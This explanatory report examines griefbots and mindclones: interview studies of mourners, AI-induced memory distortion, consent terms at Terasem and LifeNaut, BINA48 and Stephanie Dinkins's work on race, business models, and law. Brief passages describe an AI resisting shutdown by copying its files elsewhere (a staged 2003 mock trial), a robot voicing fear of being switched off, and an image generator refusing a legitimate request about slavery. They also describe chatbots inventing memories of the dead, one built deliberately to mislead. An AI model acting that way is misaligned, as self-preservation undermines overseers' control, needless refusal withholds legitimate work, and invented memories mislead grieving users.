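For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai interviewed 26 people in China who had used a simulation of a dead person for at least a month, and in some cases for two years. They recruited them on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, sometimes together with other programs. Most of the mourners had therefore made the copy themselves by telling an ordinary chatbot whom to imitate.

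Users chose what information to give the simulation. One woman gave it warm memories of her grandmother but left out matters she thought should stay in the family. When a simulation got something wrong, users usually corrected it. One woman told her simulated father that he had never talked to her that way. A man whose simulated uncle forgot things instead attributed this software fault to the uncle's old age and accepted it as part of the likeness.

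Most participants said the conversations gave them emotional relief. They could talk at any hour without wearing out their friends, and some used the simulation to say things they had left unsaid. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said talking to the simulation felt like being forgiven, although she knew it wasn't real. Many participants were wary of depending on the simulation. Its mistakes could help with this, because replies that contradicted users' memories reminded them that they were talking to a program.

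The sample leaves out people who stopped using a simulation within a month, perhaps because it upset them. It probably also favours people who are comfortable with new technology, as Li and Lan acknowledge. People outside such groups can be much more critical. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, a 2026 interview study, one participant said that a simulation very different from the remembered person would seem "ridiculous", and another called it "just a collection of data".

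### Memories that may never have happened

One of the Fudan participants showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The chatbot replied that the day had been very windy, and that the participant had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The participant did not remember this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up.

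Unless she had told the chatbot the story herself, it could have described a real event only by chance. It had a photograph and a description of a grandmother, and it generated the sort of thing a grandmother might say.

*Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (Philosophy & Technology, November 2026), by the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward, defines mnemonic distortion as a harm in which AI-generated misrepresentations of a dead person become part of how others remember them. The new material can reshape real memories or, at worst, replace them. Ward accepts that memory is already unreliable and that a sibling's version of events can also change what someone remembers. Her argument, quoted at length in SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), is that these systems carry a distinctive risk because of how the distortion comes about.

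A simulation might repeat something the person wrote, guess at their opinion, or invent an event, all in the same voice. Ward calls this *boundary conflation* and compares it to a biography of a familiar author with some invented passages left unmarked. Readers recognise much of the book as true, so they come to trust the rest. In the same way, Ana's granddaughter might believe the made-up dishwashing in Ana's story about the boat because the boat was real. Ward thinks the problem remains even if users want only a feeling of closeness, since someone who asks a simulated father about today's news will still come away with a belief about what he would have thought.

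Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. In *Slip Through the Chat*, 180 people were shown an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. The misleading summary produced some false memories, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more. However, the experiment used a chatbot designed to mislead, and it tested memories of an article rather than of a person. The effect might be weaker for memories of someone known for decades, or stronger because a mourner wants to believe.

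The scarf story is weaker evidence than it looks, because the granddaughter noticed the problem and so had not yet absorbed the invention into her memory. If she had fully believed it, she would have told Li and Lan about a windy day with her grandmother, and they would have had no reason to doubt her. Interviews after the fact will therefore tend to miss the most serious cases. A better study would ask mourners to write down their memories before they start using a simulation, then compare those notes with what they say months later.

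The philosopher Pii Telakivi is more hopeful and argues that systems such as HereAfter AI and Replika can act as "quasi-social partners" in shared remembering. One of the Fudan participants described something similar, saying that talking to her simulated grandmother had strengthened vague memories. But people who remember together can usually correct each other, because each of them was there or heard about it from someone who was. HereAfter AI's recordings can help correct a mourner's memory because they are the dead person's own account, but a language model can't if it has only what the mourner typed. Ward likewise says that the risk depends on a system's design.

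Mnemonic distortion would also make likeness harder to test. Relatives judge a griefbot by comparing it with the person they remember. If a year of conversation has changed that memory, the griefbot may seem more accurate simply because they have got used to it.

### Likeness, comfort and long-term grief

Both studies of mourners suggest that the more accurate simulation is often not the more comforting one. One Colorado participant thought the representation resembled her grandmother more closely than the reincarnation did, because her grandmother used to talk at her without listening and the third-person narration happened to have the same effect. She recognised her grandmother in it but took no comfort from it. In the Fudan study, a woman said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that, so a simulation that suited her would have been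 a less accurate copy of him.

Some likeness still seems necessary, as the stepfather's greeting shows. But mourners wanted it mainly in tone and vocabulary, which the survey-based studies of digital twins hardly measure. A twin's score on the General Social Survey might therefore not predict whether it would comfort a widow. Neither team measured likeness and comfort separately and compared them, so nobody yet knows how closely the two are related.

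It is also unknown whether griefbots help or harm people in the long run. Most people's grief eases with time whatever they do, so a participant who felt better after six months with a simulation might have felt just as good without one. Neither study had a comparison group that could settle this or followed the same people over time with a standard measure of grief, and the Colorado sessions lasted about an hour. Long follow-up matters because American psychiatrists diagnose prolonged grief disorder in adults only when severe grief lasts at least a year after the death.

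A study that could show how these simulations affect mourners would recruit people soon after a death, give a simulation to some of them at random, and follow everyone for more than a year, including those who stopped using it. Such a trial would raise ethical problems because it might harm some participants.

Scientific American reports that few rigorous studies exist and that psychologists are generally cautious about broad claims for or against griefbots. The psychologist Robert Neimeyer told the magazine that the technology was already "coming up in the lives of our clients", and that therapists have some responsibility to learn about it. For now, their advice has to rest largely on interviews with people who chose to try griefbots.

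## Ethical arguments: consent, the status of the copy, representation and control

### What people agreed to

The mourners in the Colorado and Fudan studies chose to talk to a simulation, but the dead people it imitated had no say. LifeNaut's users, by contrast, signed up for themselves and agreed in advance that the experiment might create new legal persons.

In about 2008, Seven Days quoted some of the site's early terms of use. Under these terms, a mindfile did not expire on "physical death". By submitting medical or genetic records, a user authorised the site's administrators to create a "conscious analog" once they had a "reasonable belief" that the user was legally dead, which they would have judged for themselves. Duncan and his web team had also decided to make all mindfile information public, even though the site invited people to upload medical data.

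Consent normally depends on knowing what will happen, but nobody in 2008 could describe the software that would one day run on a mindfile. Withdrawing consent was also difficult, because nobody can recall a mindfile once Terasem has beamed it into space.

Roman Mazurenko never consented to the chatbot that Kuyda made from his messages. She removed the messages that seemed too personal, but she had to guess what he would have minded. HereAfter AI's customers, by contrast, choose how to answer each question and know that relatives may play the recording, so they consent to almost exactly what the product does. That consent covers much less when software writes new sentences. Spitale and Germani point out that someone might be happy for relatives to read their diary after their death but not for an AI to use it to make new statements in their name.

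None of these arrangements settles the rights of other people described in the data. In Ana's story about the rowing boat, Paul helped take it without asking, and Ana can't consent for him. BINA48's mindfile includes an account of Bina Rothblatt's brother, which is his history as well as hers. Efforts to improve a copy make this problem worse. In *Robotic Mind Clones w/ Bruce Duncan*, the podcaster Mason objected that a mindfile holds only one person's view of a life. Duncan replied that building a robust one might take the courage to invite other people's views. Those contributors would at least know about the mindfile, but the people they described might not.

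### A person or a memorial

Terasem expected a conscious copy to have rights, and the Rothblatts presented the legal argument years before LifeNaut opened. In September 2003, at an International Bar Association meeting in San Francisco, they staged a mock trial about a customer-service computer called BINA48. In the scenario, the computer learned that its owner, the fictitious Exabit Corporation, planned to shut it down and reuse its parts, so it copied its files to a machine in Florida and asked a court to stop the company. Bina Rothblatt played the computer and Martine Rothblatt played its lawyer, according to Shelleen Greene's essay *Bina48: Gender, Race, and Queer Artificial Life* (2016). The name is older than the robot, which casts doubt on the story that 48 was Bina's age when work on the robot began.

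According to the papers for a later mock case, *Charlie Fairfax v. BINA48*, the judge refused to stop the company but suspended his ruling pending an appeal. At a second hearing in Florida in December 2005, Fonseca-Klein (2006) defended Exabit's right to disconnect or alter a system it had designed. The computer's side relied on the amendments to the US Constitution that abolished slavery and guaranteed equal protection of the law. Greene reports that the court again held that the computer was neither a person nor a citizen. This imaginary computer was not a copy of anyone, so the trials did not address what a mindclone and its original could claim from each other.

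Rothblatt recognised that granting rights to a copy also weakens the consent behind its creation. If a mindclone is a new person, the original can't consent on its behalf, just as a parent can't commit an adult child to an experiment. Rothblatt also acknowledged that the project had no research ethics committee. Such a committee would have had many questions about Rothblatt's 2008 procedure for developing mindware, under which developers would overwrite a version that was conscious but failed to show the expected signs of autonomy.

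When Seven Days asked Duncan whether he had considered the ethical implications of his work, he said he had not done so in any depth, and compared the question to asking the Wright brothers about the ethics of flight before their first take-off. The Wrights risked their own lives, but if Terasem's hypothesis is right, a failed attempt at a mindclone could harm someone who never agreed to take part.

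It would also be hard to know when that had happened. In *Building Consciousness in BINA48*, a 2019 interview with Publika, Duncan suggested that something may be conscious when it values its own life, and imagined the robot asking people not to turn it off. BINA48 came close to this in 2013, when it told Greene that never being woken again "would be like death". A year earlier, Duncan had said that people wrote everything the robot could say, so the remark is good evidence of what its writers had in mind but almost no evidence about the robot itself. A large language model could produce a similar remark because it has learned from human writing, in which people often express a fear of death.

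Makers of commercial copies treat them as tools or memorials, which creates different duties from treating them as people. If a copy is a person, deleting it is killing, even if the person it was copied from requested deletion in a will, and selling it is slavery. A routine software update might also need its permission. If the copy is a memorial, its keepers owe their duties to the dead person and the mourners. They may then have a duty to delete it, for instance if a woman asked for her copy to last only until her granddaughter grew up.

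Spitale and Germani take a position between these. They describe a digital ghost as "residual personhood", an extension of the dead person that heirs should look after but may retire permanently. Terasem could not accept permanent retirement for a conscious mindclone. Deleting a mindfile, by contrast, kills nobody, though a user who shares Terasem's hopes would lose the chance of coming back.

### Stephanie Dinkins and BINA48

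The American artist Stephanie Dinkins found it strange to have a robot that looked like a Black woman ask her about fighting for its rights. She told O’Dwyer that it still felt as if Black people did not have rights themselves (*In ‘Conversations with Bina48,’ the artist brushes with the future*, 2023).

Dinkins came across BINA48 in 2014, when a video of it appeared beside one she was showing her students. Most of the people she saw talking to it online were white. In Conversation Project NYC's *A Conversation With Stephanie Dinkins* (2018), she said she wanted to know how a Black woman had become "a beacon for this really advanced technology". Terasem let her visit because it extended the robot's knowledge partly by having it meet many people. She filmed her talks with the robot over several years as *Conversations with Bina48*.

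Dinkins repeatedly asked BINA48, "Who are your people?" *Robots, Race, and Algorithms* (Art21 Magazine, 2017) reports that the robot changed the subject when she asked what it knew about racism. When she asked whether it had experienced racism, it replied, "I actually didn't have it," according to a Medium article by Tessa Love that Low (2018) reposted as *Robots Have A Diversity Problem*. Dinkins said that if she raised family, love or race, the robot steered the conversation to consciousness and the singularity, the hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence overtakes people.

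These answers worried Dinkins because she thought the people behind the robot meant well. In Scientific American's *She asked a robot about race. The answer scared her*, she asked what would happen when developers didn't care about such questions. Wolozin's claim in *Community, Art, and AI* that BINA48 often voiced the thoughts of "well-meaning white programmers" is too simple, because the programmers included a Black man, as Dinkins noted in a film for the Ford Foundation. Dinkins herself asked who coded the robot and where its data came from, which leaves room for other causes. For example, an interviewer may not have asked about racism, or the software may have failed to find what Bina said.

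Duncan first replied that BINA48 looked African American because Bina Rothblatt is, and that Terasem had not been "trying to make BINA48 a spokesperson for all black people". This is a fair answer to anyone who expected the robot to represent a whole group, but a weaker one to Dinkins, because a copy of a particular Black woman should still contain what she knows about racism.

Duncan told Mason that the Terasem Foundation had responded by inviting Bina Rothblatt back to talk about growing up as an African American in California and the racism she had faced, and had added this to the mindfile. So the original interviews had left out a substantial part of her experience, or at least covered it too thinly. Terasem's proposed test would probably have missed this gap because it uses the mindfile for comparison.

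The funders' views may have played a part. Seven Days reported that the Rothblatts' World Against Racism Foundation, which gave money to Terasem, aimed to educate the public about "the fiction of race". Someone who regards race as a fiction might not think to ask how it had shaped a person's life. By about 2020, Duncan was saying that some of what an African American woman faces in the United States is real, and that the robot should be able to talk about it.

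More material on race doesn't necessarily make BINA48 more like Bina. According to Love, Duncan was also working with Dinkins and with celebrities including Whoopi Goldberg and Morgan Freeman to develop the robot's identity. The poet Sasha Stiles was teaching it about literature. Duncan told Mason that an exact copy was probably not practical and compared the robot to a child who comes home from school with new ideas. He told Publika that BINA48 was "like 85%" Bina but cited no measurement, and a listener can't tell whether an answer about racism reflects Bina's views.

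Greene is concerned with the robot's ownership and display as well as what it says. She compares the computer's escape in the mock trial with Harriet Jacobs's 1861 account of escaping from slavery. She also describes a 2012 event at the Apollo Theater in Harlem, where a presenter whipped a cover off BINA48 before an audience that included many Black women. The scene reminded her of Sarah Baartman, a South African woman whom showmen exhibited in nineteenth-century Europe. The comparison with Jacobs has limits, since Jacobs was describing her own life and the Rothblatts wrote the computer's story as a legal exercise. Control over the robot's appearance is a more concrete issue. In the documentary *Love Machina*, young Black women in an audience mock BINA48's operator over the robot's hair and makeup, according to a review in Paste.

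The same film shows ChatGPT being added to the robot, as the director explained in Science & Film's *BINA48 Meets ChatGPT in LOVE MACHINA*. A large language model would be much less likely to change the subject. If asked about racism, it could give a fluent, well-informed answer drawn from many other people's writing, even if the mindfile contained nothing about it. That might satisfy a visitor, but it would also hide the gap Dinkins found. She told O'Dwyer that "the more perfect things appear, the less we question them".

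Dinkins faced this problem when she built a copy of her own. *Not the Only One* is a talking artwork based on oral histories from three women in her family. The interviews were too short to teach a program to talk, so she needed more text as a base. She told Scientific American that she had trouble finding any that "didn't feel violent". Film dialogue, for example, would have brought in decades of Black characters who were servants or supportive friends. She made her own set of 40,000 lines instead, which was so small that the work often answers with non sequiturs. She preferred that to putting her family's history on top of "historic cruelty".

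Few families could do the same, and most would not want a griefbot of their grandmother that answers in non sequiturs. Commercial developers usually try to filter offensive material out of a large model, but filtering can also block painful history. In Beyond Noise's *Stephanie Dinkins*, Dinkins said that an image generator had refused to draw a slave ship because the request concerned enslavement. A griefbot with a similar filter might avoid the worst events of a person's life, while one without it might fill in the details of those events with stereotypes.

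### Who pays, and who can end it

Terasem's volunteers pay only for optional DNA storage, because the Rothblatts cover most of the cost. According to Seven Days, the couple's anti-racism foundation gave $1.6 million in about 2007 alone, including some $237,000 for a film and $64,000 for computers. Duncan told Mason in about 2020 that the Rothblatts were still the primary funders and sat on the Foundation's board. With this funding, Terasem doesn't need to sell advertising or keep its users talking. Duncan told Publika that the experiment would run for "as long as it takes."

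The weakness is that so much depends on one couple. According to Live Forever Club, the Foundation says it safekeeps mindfiles and biofiles "for future revitalization", which could mean keeping them long after both founders are dead. Donors also have their own purposes. Terasem commissioned a film about the "perils of fleshism", the belief that people must always be tied to biological bodies.

Companies have to earn money from the likeness. Spitale and Germani cite the bioethicist Craig Klugman, who compares the business to an amusement park that photographs visitors on a ride and tries to sell them the picture at the exit. A company might build a griefbot of someone's late grandfather without asking, then offer conversations with it for $9.99 a month. It might also have the bot recommend products. Spitale and Germani present these as risks and don't report a griefbot company that has done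 either.

With a subscription, the company earns more the longer a mourner keeps talking to the copy, whether or not this helps the mourner, and the copy may disappear when the payments stop. A single payment, such as the $199 HereAfter AI charged, removes the incentive to prolong use but has to cover decades of storage. Some threats to a copy come from outside the company, as when OpenAI cut off Project December.

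If a service closes, a family that has the recordings and transcripts can keep them. The griefbot is harder to save, because how it talks depends partly on a language model that belongs to someone else. The same files in another company's model would produce a somewhat different Ana. Terasem's approach has an advantage here because it separated the mindfile from the mindware from the start, so the data never depended on one program.

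### Proposed safeguards and the law

Spitale and Germani (2025) set out conditions for an acceptable digital ghost. The person must authorise it and supply the data while alive, and the people who talk to it must also agree. It should constantly make clear that it is artificial. Its purpose should be remembrance or support in grief, and it should normally stay private. Heirs should control it and be able to change, pause or end it, while the company acts only as a custodian. It should not develop beyond limits the person set.

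HereAfter AI comes close to meeting these conditions. The Mazurenko bot, Joshua Barbeau's simulation of his fiancée and the homemade copies in the Fudan study all fail the first one, prior consent. Strictly requiring such consent would exclude many people who say a simulation helped them, especially after a sudden death. The rule would also be very hard to enforce against someone making a copy at home. The case for it is still strong when a company sells the copy or shows it to the public, since the dead person can't object and others profit.

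Disclosure is easier to achieve but solves less than it seems to. The mourners in both studies already knew they were talking to a program. A notice that the whole conversation is artificial doesn't help Ana's granddaughter work out that the boat was real and the dishwashing was not. Marking which statements come from the person's own records would help more, but it would also interrupt the illusion some users want.

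The case of Qiao Renliang, a Chinese singer, is a good argument for family control. After his death, fans made an AI avatar of him without asking his parents, who said it "exposed scars". But families can also misuse a likeness. In 2025 the relatives of Christopher Pelkey, who died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona, made an avatar of him that spoke forgiving words to his killer in court. Spitale and Germani would rule this out, because being killed might have changed Pelkey's views and no data could show how, yet their proposal would put his family in charge. Families also disagree. If Ana's son finds her copy unbearable and her granddaughter talks to it every week, letting heirs decide doesn't settle which of them should win.

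In Scientific American in March 2026, Dinkins instead urged communities to give their own stories to AI developers, so that systems would know them "from the inside out". This could improve the material a language model uses to fill gaps, but people would have to give more data to an industry that, as she accepts, already exploits them.

Spitale and Germani note that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not protect the data of the dead. It does protect living people, so Paul could have rights over what a company does with Ana's story about him. Member states can make their own rules for the data of the dead, and since 2016 French law has allowed people to leave instructions about keeping, deleting or sharing their data after death.

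In the United States, the clearest legal protection covers famous people. A New York law has covered digital replicas of dead performers since 2021. California's Assembly Bill 1836, which took effect in January 2025, lets heirs claim at least $10,000 from anyone who uses a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in a film or sound recording without consent, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. A "deceased personality" is someone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death or because of it. Neither law would normally apply to someone who describes a grandmother who wasn't famous to a chatbot and talks to the result in private.
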